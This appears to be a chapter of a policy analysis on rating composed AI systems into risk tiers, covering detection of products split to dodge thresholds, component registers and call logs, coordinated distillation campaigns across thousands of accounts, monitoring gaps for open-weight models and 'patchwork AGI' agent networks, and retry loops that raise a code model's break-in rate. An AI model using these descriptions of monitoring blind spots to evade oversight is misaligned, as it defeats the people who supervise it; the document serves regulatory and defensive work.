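In a removal test, an assessor takes one module away and checks whether the others still have a use and a buyer. The test has no official status, but it is a practical way to examine whether a component is "genuinely separable" in the sense of the draft guidelines.

1. Disconnect one module in a test copy of the product.
2. Run each remaining module on the task that its own filing describes, and record whether it completes the task.
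3. Ask for sales and usage records of customers who have the remaining modules without the missing one. Usage matters because a single sale to a friendly company proves little.
4. Reconnect the module and repeat the steps with the next one.

In the hiring product, the parser passes if payroll departments without a ranker buy and use it. Without the parser, the ranker has no structured data to compare. If the ranker works equally well with another company's parser, this parser and the ranker are probably separate products until a customer connects them. If the ranker can read only this parser's output, the assessor should rate them together.

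Failing the test doesn't prove evasion. An add-on that translates the ranker's screens into Polish has no use without the ranker, but its maker may have had no higher tier to avoid. The assessor can include the add-on in the ranker's rating.

The test can expose products that are separate only on paper, but it can't show that a combination of genuinely separate products is safe. The break-in system would pass easily, because programmers buy code models, sandboxes and job runners separately for ordinary work. The four linked hospital systems that Schnurr describes would probably pass too, since each has its own vendor and purpose. The ward alarm could still monitor patients without the pre-operative risk score, although it couldn't use the score to set tighter limits for high-risk patients.

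### Bunching below a threshold

An assessor with many filings can also look for splitting across all of them. If developers arrange their products to stay under a numerical threshold, an unusual number of cases will lie just below it. Economists call this bunching. To measure it, an analyst sorts the cases into bins of equal width and fits a smooth curve to the bins away from the threshold. The curve gives the number of cases to expect near the threshold if the threshold had no effect.

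> Excess mass: B = Σ (nⱼ − mⱼ)
>
> Relative excess: b = B / (average of mⱼ)

Here nⱼ is the observed number of cases in bin j, mⱼ is the number the curve predicts, and the sum covers the bins just below the threshold. Suppose a scheme has a threshold at 100 risk points and the curve predicts 80 products between 90 and 95 points and 70 between 95 and 100. The regulator observes 95 and 130, respectively. The excess is 15 + 60 = 75, and b = 75/75 = 1, so the window holds one extra bin's worth of products.

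The analyst should also look for missing products above the threshold, because some splits don't add to the excess just below it. If a developer divides a 120-point system into modules of 95 and 25 points, the 95-point module adds to the excess. Two 60-point modules don't, because they fall well below the window. Either split leaves one fewer product at 120 points.

Onji (2006), in *The response of firms to eligibility thresholds*, used a related method to study Japanese companies that split to gain a tax advantage. Japan introduced a 3% VAT in April 1989. Companies with annual sales below 500 million yen (about $3.3 million) could use a simplified calculation, which for most industries presumed that taxed purchases were 80% of sales. A company with lower purchases kept part of the tax that its customers had paid:

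> annual gain = 3% × sales × (actual value-added share − 20%)

Value added is the part of sales not spent on taxed purchases. For a typical manufacturer with value added at 35% of sales and sales at the threshold, the gain was about 2.3 million yen, or $15,000. If its sales rose above the threshold, it lost the whole gain. A company with sales of a billion yen could gain twice as much by splitting in half.

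Onji compared the sales of companies in corporate groups in 1988 and 1990, with about 14,800 companies in each year's sample. The relative frequency of companies rose by 12.4% at the threshold of 500 million yen and by 15.5% at 475 million. It fell between 570 million and 990 million. Changes in the companies' age, industry, region and size explained only about 5% of the rise at the threshold. As a check, Onji ran the same tests on 1998 and 2000, when the 500 million yen threshold did not apply, and found no significant difference.

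Some companies may have changed the distribution by holding back sales instead of splitting, so Onji examined newly founded companies and estimated that the tax influenced 10.7% to 12.7% of those founded between July 1988 and March 1991. Much of the response came within a year and a half of the law taking effect. Annual gains of $10,000 to $25,000 per company were enough to prompt it, mainly among smaller groups. The Commission estimates that bringing an AI system into compliance costs less than that, at €6,000–7,000, but a start-up that also avoids building a quality management system could save far more.

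One trucking group left the kind of evidence an assessor would look for. The group founded a company in November 1988, as the tax bill was passing the lower house of parliament. The new company shared its legal representative, telephone number and address with an existing delivery company. Together the two had sales of 529 million yen, just over the threshold. The group founded a third company in 1990 and merged it into the delivery company in 1994, after the government reduced the tax advantage. Onji estimates that the three companies gained 14 million yen over 1989–1991. The timing supports a tax motive, though Onji has to assume that the new company's business had previously belonged to the delivery company.

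Japan already had rules against such splits, but they were weak. Even where they applied, a subsidiary in a different industry category from its parent counted as separate in later years. An AI scheme that grouped modules only within the same product category would have a similar gap, because a CV parser and a ranker could be in different categories.

The journal version, Onji (2009), suggests that firms in other settings may often pose as several smaller ones. But the method needs many cases. Even with thousands of companies, the excess of companies between 400 million and 500 million yen was significant only at the 10% level in Onji's main analysis, and it disappeared when Onji smoothed the curve more heavily.

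Frontier AI has far fewer cases. If the curve predicts four models just below a compute threshold and a regulator observes seven, chance alone would produce at least that many about 11% of the time. An excess of 12.4%, like the rise Onji found at the threshold, would be half a model. That excess would be two standard deviations above the prediction only if the curve predicted about 260 models in the window. The EU also allows a 30% error in compute estimates, which blurs the data as heavy smoothing would. Bunching analysis would be more useful for a certification scheme that gives thousands of products a numerical score. It doesn't work for the EU's listed high-risk uses, because they have no numerical threshold.

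### False alarms among filings

Even an accurate screening method produces mostly false alarms if few developers split their systems. Suppose 1% of 10,000 filings are concealed splits, and the screening method detects 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the other filings.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concealed split | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No split | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| All filings | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

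Only 90 of the 585 flags (about 15%) are correct. A regulator that rejected every flagged filing would wrongly reject 495 products. For half the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.9%. If 10% of the filings were splits, the same method would give 900 correct flags and 450 false ones.

A flag should therefore lead to a second check that takes little work, such as a request for invoices or a removal test. If that check has the same error rates and its errors are independent, 81 splits and about 25 honest filings will still be flagged, so 77% of the remaining flags will be correct. Independence is doubtful, though, because a small company with good modular engineering could look suspicious in both checks for the same reason. The second check should use a different kind of evidence from the screening to reduce this risk.

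### Registers and call logs after approval

Once a product is on the market, customers can connect it to things the assessor never saw. A register of components makes unexpected connections easier to notice. It lists each component's version and provider, the connections the rating covers, and the connections that would require a new rating.

| Component | Connections the rating covers | Connection that needs a new rating |
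|---|---|---|
| CV parser | Payroll import, personnel archive | Any tool that scores or ranks applicants |
| Code model | Editor in which a person reviews each program | Sandbox that reports results back to the model |
| Sandbox | Tests that a person starts | Job runner that starts tests automatically |

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes something similar for markets in which AI agents hire one another. Each agent registers roles such as "data analyst" or "code executor", and the market's software gives it only the data and tools that those roles need. Every agent, including those created by other agents, also has a cryptographic identifier tied to its owner's verified legal identity. Compartments can separate risky activities. For example, an agent that executes code would have to send any request to a data-access agent through a slow, monitored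 gateway.

Logs of calls between services show whether customers keep to the register. They can record the time, the account, the calling and receiving components, and the type of output, without storing the CV or program itself. Tomašev and colleagues suggest an append-only record in which each entry carries a mathematical fingerprint of the one before it, so that later changes can be detected. An assessor can use the log to draw a graph with components as points and calls as arrows. Any arrow that the register doesn't cover needs an explanation. So does any loop, because a system that repeatedly sends results back to a model may be making checked attempts. The graph of the break-in system would show as many as 60 calls from the code model to the sandbox for each target.

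But if an employer uses company A's parser and company B's ranker, both companies may miss the connection. A's log shows that the employer converted 200 CVs, and B's log shows that the employer ranked 200 applicants a few minutes later. Only someone with both logs and a common identifier for the employer can recognise the combined system.

### Changes that trigger a new rating

A rating should state in advance which changes will reopen it. For a composed system, these include:

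- a connection, permission or data source that the register doesn't cover;
- a new model in an existing slot;
- a higher limit on attempts, running time or spending;
- a new use or a new group of affected people;
- an update to a component whose output other components use.

Under the AI Act, a substantial modification of a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment. Recital 128 lists a change of software architecture among the changes that may affect compliance, which could cover new connections between modules. Changes planned in the original assessment don't count as substantial modifications, so providers can choose strategically how broadly to define that assessment, as Schnurr points out. The vendor of a hiring tool could, for example, plan for yearly retraining on recent applications, an extension from shop-floor jobs to all jobs, or a new underlying general-purpose model.

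An assessor can reduce this discretion by asking for limits in the change plan. The assessor can check a limit such as "updates that change fewer than 2% of recommendations in a fixed set of test cases", but "model updates" is too broad. The last trigger in the list covers chains such as the hospital's. The provider of the updated component should notify everyone who receives its output, and those recipients should repeat their own tests. Schnurr identifies Article 72 of the Act, on monitoring after sale, as particularly relevant to such systems.

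### Measuring how much a model has changed

Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) wrote *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service. They ask when a modified general-purpose model should count as a new model, and propose ways to measure the effect of a modification. Whether a high-risk system has undergone a substantial modification is a different legal question, but the measurements can inform both decisions.

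Their preferred method compares capability profiles. An evaluator estimates the level of the original and the altered model in each of four cognitive domains, then adds up the differences:

> d = |o₁ − a₁| + |o₂ − a₂| + |o₃ − a₃| + |o₄ − a₄|

Here o and a are the levels of the original and the altered model. Pacchiardi and colleagues also consider using only the largest difference, but they prefer the sum because it captures changes in every domain. The sum also accumulates if successive updates move each capability in a consistent direction. Suppose each of five updates raises one capability by 0.5 and the threshold for a new model is 1. Each version differs from the previous one by less than the threshold, but the fifth differs from the original by 2.5. A rater should therefore compare each version with the last rated version.

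For risk tiers, the largest difference may be more informative than the total. Starting from levels of (3, 3, 3, 3), one update could lead to (4, 4, 4, 3) and another to (3, 3, 3, 6). Both have a total difference of 3, but the second is more worrying if the fourth capability is dangerous. A rater should also separate gains from losses, since a gain and a loss of the same size have the same absolute value.

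Another method compares answers to individual multiple-choice questions. Two models can be equally accurate but get different questions right. The score, called CAPA, corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

> κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than two independent models of the same accuracy would show. Suppose both versions answer 80% of four-option questions correctly and choose the same option 85% of the time. The simpler version of the score, κ, uses only the chosen answers. Expected agreement is then 0.8² + 0.2² × 1/3, or about 65%, so κ is about 0.57. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider this method better for narrow changes in a chosen subject, but its result depends heavily on the questions.

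Testing every modified model is expensive, so Pacchiardi and colleagues also suggest proxies such as the cost of the modification, the compute and data it used, and how many parameters it changed. Researchers would first have to establish how well each proxy predicts a change in behaviour. For example, they could store several models at 8, 6 and 4 bits per number and measure how their profiles change. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe this experiment but don't run it, and they leave all thresholds to policymakers. They also doubt developers will soon be able to guarantee in advance how far fine-tuning can change a model, which is a reason to be cautious about broad change plans.

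These methods miss re-bundling if the evaluator applies them only to models. Pacchiardi and colleagues classify prompts, scaffolds and tools as techniques that leave the underlying model unmodified. The code model in the break-in system doesn't change when someone connects the sandbox, so both methods would show no change even though the system's success rate rises from 5% to 95%. An evaluator can instead apply the same calculations to the assembled system, using its profile at the last rating as the baseline.

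### What AI laboratories found by linking accounts

Someone who assembles a system from online services may use several accounts, so an assessor may need to know which accounts belong together. The best public evidence on this comes from cases where a company distilled a competitor's model without permission. Detecting distillation is similar to detecting re-bundling because, in both cases, requests that look ordinary individually can serve a single purpose.

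Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) states that three Chinese laboratories used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million exchanges, Moonshot for more than 3.4 million and DeepSeek for more than 150,000. The average was about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach legitimately, so a limit on each account's use might have missed much of the activity.

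Some signals linked accounts to each other or to an organisation through shared payment methods, synchronised timing, related network addresses and request metadata. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms. Other signals came from the requests themselves. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst. One such prompt is harmless, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at one narrow capability, form a recognisable pattern. The timing of MiniMax's campaign also matched its public product plans, and Anthropic detected the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training.

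Later reports describe larger campaigns. According to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges to operators affiliated with Alibaba, who used more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* reports over 151 million exchanges from May to July, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. The periods overlap, so the totals shouldn't be added. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published in September, describes a campaign that began by the first week of July and aimed to extract the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models.

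One company's logs may show only part of a campaign. The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) report in a joint advisory that the Chinese companies they accuse of distillation spread their activity over several providers. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other laboratories, cloud providers and authorities. A rating scheme would need a similar arrangement to recognise a system whose modules run on different platforms.

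This evidence shows that large-scale coordination can leave visible traces, but it comes from companies describing their own successes. Anthropic competes with the laboratories it accuses and campaigns for export controls, and it gave no false-alarm rate in its February account. In testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) said the leading companies' efforts to detect and prevent misuse in general had had "mixed success", and that there was a trade-off between these efforts and easy access to their products.

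False links are a serious risk because there are so many possible pairs of accounts. A provider with one million accounts has about 500 billion. If coincidences such as a shared office network link one innocent pair in a million, the provider gets 500,000 false links. Assessors should therefore look for groups of accounts that share several unusual features. A customer that re-bundles two modules for its own use may make only a few hundred calls through one ordinary account, leaving much weaker evidence than a distillation campaign.

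### What monitoring can't reach

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, create the largest gap in monitoring. Someone who runs such a model on a private computer and connects it to a local sandbox makes no calls that an outside provider can log. A register can list the model, and its rating can include warnings against certain connections, but nobody outside will see whether the user follows them. For these models, the assessor should test likely combinations before release, because later monitoring may never reveal them.

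Users can also join products into a system by hand, without any software connection. For example, a personnel officer might copy a parser's output into a chatbot and ask for a ranking. The parser's log would end with an ordinary download, and the chatbot's log would begin with pasted text. An employer can find this out by asking staff how they work, but a product vendor usually can't.

Detailed records can expose confidential information. A data-flow map may disclose trade secrets, and a call log can reveal which applicants an employer considered or which patients a hospital treated. Recording only the type and time of each call reduces this exposure but omits content that might distinguish a harmless loop from a dangerous one. An independent assessor can inspect full records on the developer's premises and take away only the findings, though this is easier for a rating dispute than for continuous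 monitoring of thousands of customers.

### Patchwork AGI

Registers and logs are easiest to use when a person or company has assembled the system. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind consider a case where no one has. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can perform any task humans routinely perform. Their "patchwork AGI" hypothesis is that this level of capability may first appear in a network of less capable agents with complementary skills, possibly belonging to many owners.

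They use a financial report to explain the mechanism. One agent plans the work and has a second find company filings. A third extracts the figures, a fourth writes code to analyse trends, and the first combines the results. None of them could produce the report alone. In a large market, agents could find and hire each other through common communication standards, and people might supply some of the skills the agents lack. A better method of assigning tasks could then suddenly raise the network's capability, even if no agent had changed.

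*Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026), a theoretical paper on groups of agents, also concludes that an operator could produce system-wide coordination by improving only the routing and communication between agents, and that tests of each agent would not detect the change. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), which proposes institutions to govern economies of AI agents, acknowledges that its own monitoring isn't designed for this case, because every agent could pass its audit while nobody measured the group's capability.

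Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for tasks that a network routinely completes but none of its members can do alone. An overseer could track the hardest tasks that groups of agents solve, how often new partnerships produce new abilities, and whether the call graph shows stable groups of agents that communicate heavily with each other. If capability grows gradually, the rate of growth may be more informative than any single threshold. The market they propose also has "circuit breakers" that slow or stop activity when, for instance, transactions between agents suddenly multiply.

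The hypothesis is still a forecast, and Tomašev and colleagues say their framework is for future large networks rather than today's. They argued partly from the limits of individual models, since most could then complete only software tasks of less than three hours. AISI has since estimated a time horizon of about 14 hours for leading models on hacking tasks, so one model may reach a given level before a network does. The experiments with planning tasks also showed that adding agents can make a system worse. Neither point rules out a network that combines strong models with tools and data that no single owner has.

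A patchwork system would be hard to fit into existing tiers, because a provider normally files for a product it controls. The operator of the market or communication platform might be the only party that can see enough of the network to notice a new capability. Tomašev and colleagues propose that such a market admit only agents with verified owners and run in a controlled environment, with limited access to the open internet and financial systems. They recognise that these restrictions reduce the market's economic value, since the agents are useful largely because they can act in the outside world.

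## Narrowing the approved scope until the lower tier fits

Some systems with a clear provider and a thorough test report are still hard to place in a tier. A system is borderline if measurement error, or an unsettled decision about its boundary, means it could fall in either of two tiers. In the break-in scheme, where tier 1 ends at a 10% success rate, a system that succeeds twice in 60 trials has an estimated rate of 3.3% but an upper bound of 10.1%, so it could belong in tier 1 or tier 2. The interview summariser is borderline because its boundary is unsettled. It is high-risk if its notes count as part of the hiring system, but may carry only transparency duties if they don't.

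A larger test or better evidence about how customers use the product may settle which tier applies. If not, the rater can assign the higher tier, or the developer can reduce the system's scope. Reducing scope means changing the system or its permitted use so that the lower rating is accurate. It differs from a waiver, which excuses a system from a duty without changing it, and from a new product description, which doesn't change what the system can do.

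### What a developer can remove or limit

| Change | How to enforce it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a skill | Leave the relevant material out of training, or train the model to perform badly on it | A user retrains the model or supplies the missing knowledge |
| Remove a tool | Ship the product without it and block replacements | Another tool does the same job |
| Remove a permission | Withhold the password or access key | An administrator grants it later |
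| Limit users or places | Verify customers' identity and location | Customers share accounts or disguise their location |
| Limit volume | Count attempts on the provider's server | A customer opens more accounts |
| Cut a connection | Remove the interface between two components | A customer writes a connector or copies results by hand |

Removing one tool may achieve little if the others can do the same job. An agent without a web browser can still download pages if it can write and run its own programs, so the developer would also have to block network access.

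A volume limit can work, but the developer has to choose the number carefully. The code model in the break-in system succeeds in 5% of attempts. If attempts are independent and a perfect checker reports each success, at least one of two attempts on a target succeeds 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% of the time, just under the 10% threshold for tier 1. An evaluator would need about 38,000 trials to show reliably that a rate this close to the threshold is below it. A limit of one attempt gives 5%, which is much easier to confirm. But if the limit applies to each account, a customer with ten accounts gets ten attempts at the same target and succeeds 40% of the time, so the provider should count attempts per verified customer.

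Cutting the connection between the code model and the sandbox stops the automatic retries, but a person could still read each result and request another attack. At two minutes per attempt, 60 attempts would take two hours, which wouldn't deter a determined attacker. Cutting the connection would be more effective in a product that makes thousands of small decisions an hour, because nobody could copy the results fast enough.

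### Air pollution permits with enforceable limits

The nearest legal model is the "synthetic minor" permit under the US Clean Air Act, which lets a plant that could pollute enough to count as a major source stay in the minor class by accepting enforceable limits on its operation. A company that wants to build a major source must first pass a demanding review and install the best available pollution controls. A plant is generally major if it could emit 250 tons of a pollutant a year, but the Code of Federal Regulations (2019) sets the threshold at 100 tons for certain types, including large fossil-fuel power stations. State programmes for minor sources also cover synthetic minor plants, according to *Proposed Revisions to Minor New Source Review Public Participation Requirements*, a summary by the consultancy ALL4.

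The classification depends on a plant's "potential to emit", not on what its owner expects to emit. Hunt and Seitz (1989), in *Guidance on Limiting Potential to Emit in New Source Permitting*, explain the calculation used by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA):

> potential to emit = emission rate at full capacity × share of capacity used × hours of operation

If a permit limits neither capacity nor hours, the calculation assumes that the plant runs at full capacity for all 8,760 hours of the year. Pollution controls count only if the permit requires them. Under the 1989 guidance, a limit also had to be enforceable by the federal government and checkable in practice. Limits on hours or production should generally cover no more than a month, so that inspectors don't have to wait a year to prove a violation.

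Suppose a rock-crushing plant releases 60 pounds of dust an hour at full capacity. A US ton is 2,000 pounds.

| Permit condition | Calculation | Potential to emit | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 × 8,760 / 2,000 | 262.8 tons | Major |
| At most 240 tons of dust a year | Condition doesn't count | 262.8 tons | Major |
| At most 8,000 hours a year | Period too long to count | 262.8 tons | Major |
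| At most 666 hours a month | 60 × 7,992 / 2,000 | 239.8 tons | Minor |
| Filter that removes 99% of dust, with monitoring | 262.8 × 0.01 | 2.6 tons | Minor |

The owner could instead try to stay under the threshold by dividing the plant between two companies, each with potential emissions of 131.4 tons. The Code of Federal Regulations prevents this with a single-source test. Activities count as one source if they belong to the same industrial group, are on contiguous or adjacent properties, and are under common control. The two halves of the crushing plant meet all three conditions if the companies have the same owner, so their emissions again add up to 262.8 tons.

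EPA's *"Adjacent" Guidance* confirms that all three conditions must hold, so a plant divided between truly independent owners would count as two sources. To adapt the test to AI, a rater could replace adjacency with a data connection and the industrial group with a shared listed use. The rater should not require common control, because the Commission's rule on split architectures applies to connected components regardless of who owns them.

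### Why a bare promise to emit less did not count

*US v. Louisiana-Pacific Corp* (Arraj, 1987) established which limits a plant can rely on. The company's permit conditions capped carbon monoxide at 78 tons a year and volatile organic compounds at 101.5 tons, but these caps did not restrict how it operated. Judge Alfred Arraj of the federal district court in Colorado therefore ignored them when calculating potential emissions. He would have counted limits on operating hours or on the material a plant burns or produces.

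Arraj's main practical reason was that inspectors can check hours and production against purchasing records, accounts and internal correspondence, but compliance with a cap on actual emissions "would be virtually impossible to verify or enforce". In 1988 the court found that the company had broken the rules at one plant, but that EPA had failed to prove its case about another. The court imposed a $65,000 penalty even though EPA said the company had gained no economic benefit from the violation.

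Hunt and Seitz allow narrow exceptions. A short-term emission cap can qualify if operating settings for the pollution controls are hard to specify and a monitor measures emissions continuously. For AI, a promise to keep harmful outputs below a set number might deserve similar treatment if the provider could detect and record every one. A provider can usually count attempts much more reliably than harm, so a limit on attempts is the better condition.

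EPA also considers a permit void from the start if its limits don't reflect how the owner plans to run the plant. Hunt and Seitz give the example of a 12.5-megawatt generating unit permitted to run only 240 hours a year, although its designers intended it to run continuously. Investigators can look for a loan application that promises more output than the permit allows, forecasts that would take more than the permitted hours to meet, or an application for a major-source permit filed at about the same time. For an AI product limited to one attempt per target, the equivalent would be a sales forecast that assumes customers will make 60 attempts per target.

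Owners sometimes change their plans in good faith. If relaxing a limit turns a minor source into a major one, the full review applies as though construction had not yet begun, so the owner can't use the existing plant as grounds for an easier test.

The minor class can receive less public scrutiny, which makes weak limits harder to notice. EPA's *Minor New Source Review Program Air Permitting Public Participation Requirements* (2026), a proposed rule, would let state and local agencies decide whether, when and how much the public takes part in minor-source permitting. An AI scheme could publish the limits that justify a lower tier, so that customers and competitors can report products that exceed them.

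### Disclaimers in the Commission's draft

In paragraph 12 of the draft's general principles, the European Commission considers that excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough to narrow a system's scope if the product's examples, positioning or overall presentation promote that use. Suppose the maker of the scoring model sells it as a general text-comparison service and forbids recruitment in its terms. The system is still high-risk if the maker's website demonstrates the service by ranking 200 CVs against a job advert.

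If a provider presents a system as useful for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose, particularly if they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. An effective limit on use must be clear, concrete, and consistent across the instructions, contracts, sales material and technical documents.

The rule is less demanding than *Louisiana-Pacific*, because paragraph 12 doesn't require the provider to block the excluded use. If every document consistently excludes hiring, a customer who ranks applicants anyway is probably misusing the service, and may become the provider of a high-risk system. That may settle who has legal duties under the AI Act, but the service can still rank applicants just as well. A scheme that rates effective capability should therefore give no credit for the exclusion unless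 the provider enforces it, for instance by rejecting files that contain CVs. The evaluator should then test the block by pasting the same text without names and headings.

### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Chinese laboratory Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro and measured the effect. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material and 33.3% for the older Kimi K3.

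Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot traced the model's growing hacking ability to security content in its general training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. For the comparison, the company removed both but kept ordinary programming tasks. In the test, the model received a program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control of the program. The targets included the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, with its defences switched on.

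The cut doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but it probably would not change the model's tier. In the break-in scheme, for example, any success rate above 50% is in tier 3. More attempts could also cancel the reduction. If attempts were independent, the released model would solve about 42% of tasks in one attempt and about 94% in five, more than the uncut version solved in three. Some tasks may be beyond the model however many attempts it gets, so repetition would probably help less than this estimate suggests.

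Moonshot wanted to avoid extending what the most capable AI systems can do in cyberattacks, not to move the model to a lower tier. It said the released model remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. By Moonshot's own count, the rival open model DeepSeek V4.1-Flash scored 85.7%. This comparison supports a claim that the release adds little to the existing danger, but the fact that another model is worse would not change a risk tier based on absolute capability.

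Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of K3, which could already exploit software flaws. Security material was left out of the later training, but that doesn't remove what K3 had learned. Maier also points out that the hacking ability came with broad programming data, so removing it completely might require making the model much worse at programming.

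Outside tests suggest that substantial hacking ability remains. The AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) compared the released model with Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June, on three simulated networks. Kimi completed one network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, according to Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026). Ten attempts are too few to rank the models, and the networks had no active defenders. But Kimi refused none of the tasks, and each successful attack cost only about $42.

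### Limits on models with public weights

Limits on users, places and volume work only if someone can refuse requests. Once a model's weights are public, anyone who downloads them can choose the tools, the connections and the number of attempts, and the developer can't recall the copies. Only restrictions built into the weights stay with the model, and users can undo those with further training.

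*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested how long the removal of knowledge lasts. The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. The stricter filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main training run, and they saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the missing material. Earlier methods, which suppress knowledge after training, usually failed within a few hundred steps.

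When O'Brien and colleagues gave a filtered model a passage containing the answer, it answered questions about biological threats well, so adding a search tool to the system could restore much of what the filter removed. Another safeguard, which disrupts the model's processing of harmful topics, reduced this problem, but no defence they tested withstood further training combined with supplied passages.

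Other experiments found that filtering is much easier to undo. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) used medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge, in models with up to about one billion parameters. After filtering alone, training the largest model on about 100,000 tokens of medical text was enough for it to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. Glarou and Jaggi then added a training step after every 50 ordinary steps to make the model worse at predicting medical documents. Undoing this took about 2.1 million tokens, roughly 20 times as many, but still only 0.01% of the original training data.

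The studies used different subjects, model sizes and measures of recovery, so 300 million and 100,000 tokens aren't directly comparable. O'Brien and colleagues asked factual questions about biological threats, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicted medical text. Both suggest that changes made during a model's main training run last longer than changes made after it. Neither shows how well the methods would work on hacking or on a model as large as Kimi, which has nearly three trillion parameters. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents. Hacking ability that grows out of ordinary programming doesn't fit that description well.

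Obtaining suitable text may be a bigger obstacle than paying for the computation. O'Brien and colleagues note that building the dataset they used and its related tests cost more than $200,000. A rater can therefore specify an attacker's budget for both data and computing, and test whether an attacker with that budget could restore the skill.

A provider that keeps its weights private could also remove dangerous knowledge from the model and then give trusted users a database containing it, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest. The configurations with and without the database would need separate ratings, because the one with the database can do more.

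### From a proposed limit to an approval

Suppose the developer of the break-in system wants a tier-1 rating. It offers to stop the sandbox from returning results to the code model and to allow only one attack per target.

1. The developer proposes the limit in terms that someone can check. "One attack per target for each verified customer" is specific enough, but "for responsible use only" is not. It also explains why the limit should bring the system into tier 1.
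2. The developer enforces each condition separately. It removes the return connection and counts attacks on a server that customers can't change. If the counter fails, the missing connection still prevents automatic retries.
3. The evaluator re-tests the narrowed system and tries to defeat the limits with extra accounts, a homemade connector and other tools. The old score doesn't apply to the new configuration.
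4. The rater writes the limits into the approval, along with the records that will prove compliance. A monthly report is better than a yearly one, and the rater should be able to inspect the underlying logs.
5. The approval becomes void if anyone lifts a limit. The developer must then apply for a rating of the wider system as if it had never had an approval. If the developer never intended to keep the limit, the rater can treat the approval as void from the beginning.

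The re-test may need more trials than the original test. If the narrowed system's true success rate is 5%, it belongs in tier 1, but it would meet the requirement of at most one success in 60 trials only about one time in five. With 200 trials, up to 12 successes keep the upper bound below 10%, and the system would pass about four times in five. A developer that repeats the 60-trial test until the system passes has not shown that the limit works.

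A limit can also become inadequate while it is still in force. If a new version of the code model succeeds 15% of the time, a limit of one attack per target no longer qualifies the system for tier 1, so the approval should cover only the tested version.

### When narrowing is another way to split

A developer could use this procedure to get official approval for splitting a system. It might remove the ranker from a hiring suite, get a lower tier for the rest, and sell the ranker through a sister company. The suite's approved scope would be narrower, but employers could still buy the same system in two transactions.

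The emissions rules help distinguish reducing a product's scope from splitting it. Running a crushing plant for fewer hours reduces its dust, but dividing the plant between two owners does not. For an AI product, the rater should ask where the removed part went and how easily a customer can get it back. If the developer or a linked company still supplies the part, and customers can reconnect it with little work, the rater should test the parts together. The same applies if a company files several narrow versions of one product and lets a customer hold licences for all of them.

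This answer is incomplete when an unrelated company sells a substitute. An employer might buy the narrowed suite and add another vendor's ranker, even though the suite's developer has genuinely left the market for ranking tools. Refusing the lower tier would penalise the developer for a product it doesn't control and remove its reason to narrow the system. The rater can instead approve the suite as sold at the lower tier, state that connecting any ranker requires a new rating, and leave the employer responsible for the system it assembles. But if the suite comes with a ready-made connector for the other company's ranker, the developer hasn't really removed the connection.

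## Waivers and how they differ from a narrower scope

A developer that can't narrow its system enough to fit the lower tier may instead ask for a waiver of one of the higher tier's duties. A waiver doesn't change the system or its tier. Let E be the facts a rating is based on (what the system can do and where people may use it), T the tier, and D(T) the duties in that tier.

> Narrower scope: E changes to E′, so the tier falls to T′ and the duties become D(T′)
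>
> Waiver: E and T stay the same, and the duties become D(T) minus the waived duty

The break-in system belongs in tier 1 if it has an enforced limit of one attack per target, and in tier 3 if it doesn't. Suppose tier 3 requires an outside security audit before sale, but the authority lets the developer sell the unlimited version for three months while the auditors finish. Buyers get a system that still breaks into 95% of the test computers.

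| | Narrower scope | Waiver |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining risk | Falls, if the limit holds | Stays the same, apart from what extra safeguards remove |
| Evidence needed | A test of the narrowed system | Proof of need, and of safeguards that replace the waived duty |
| Reversibility | Lifting the limit voids the approval | The permission lapses or the authority withdraws it, but users may depend on the system by then |
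| Precedent | Anyone who accepts the same limit can get the same tier | Others ask for the same favour, and the holder asks for a renewal |
| Joining another system | The combination needs its own rating | The combination needs its own rating and owes every duty of its tier |

A register should show the waiver without changing the tier, for instance "tier 3, audit waived until 31 March". If the entry is changed to "tier 1", anyone who later rates a larger product containing the system will set that product's minimum tier too low.

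### The AI Act's own waiver

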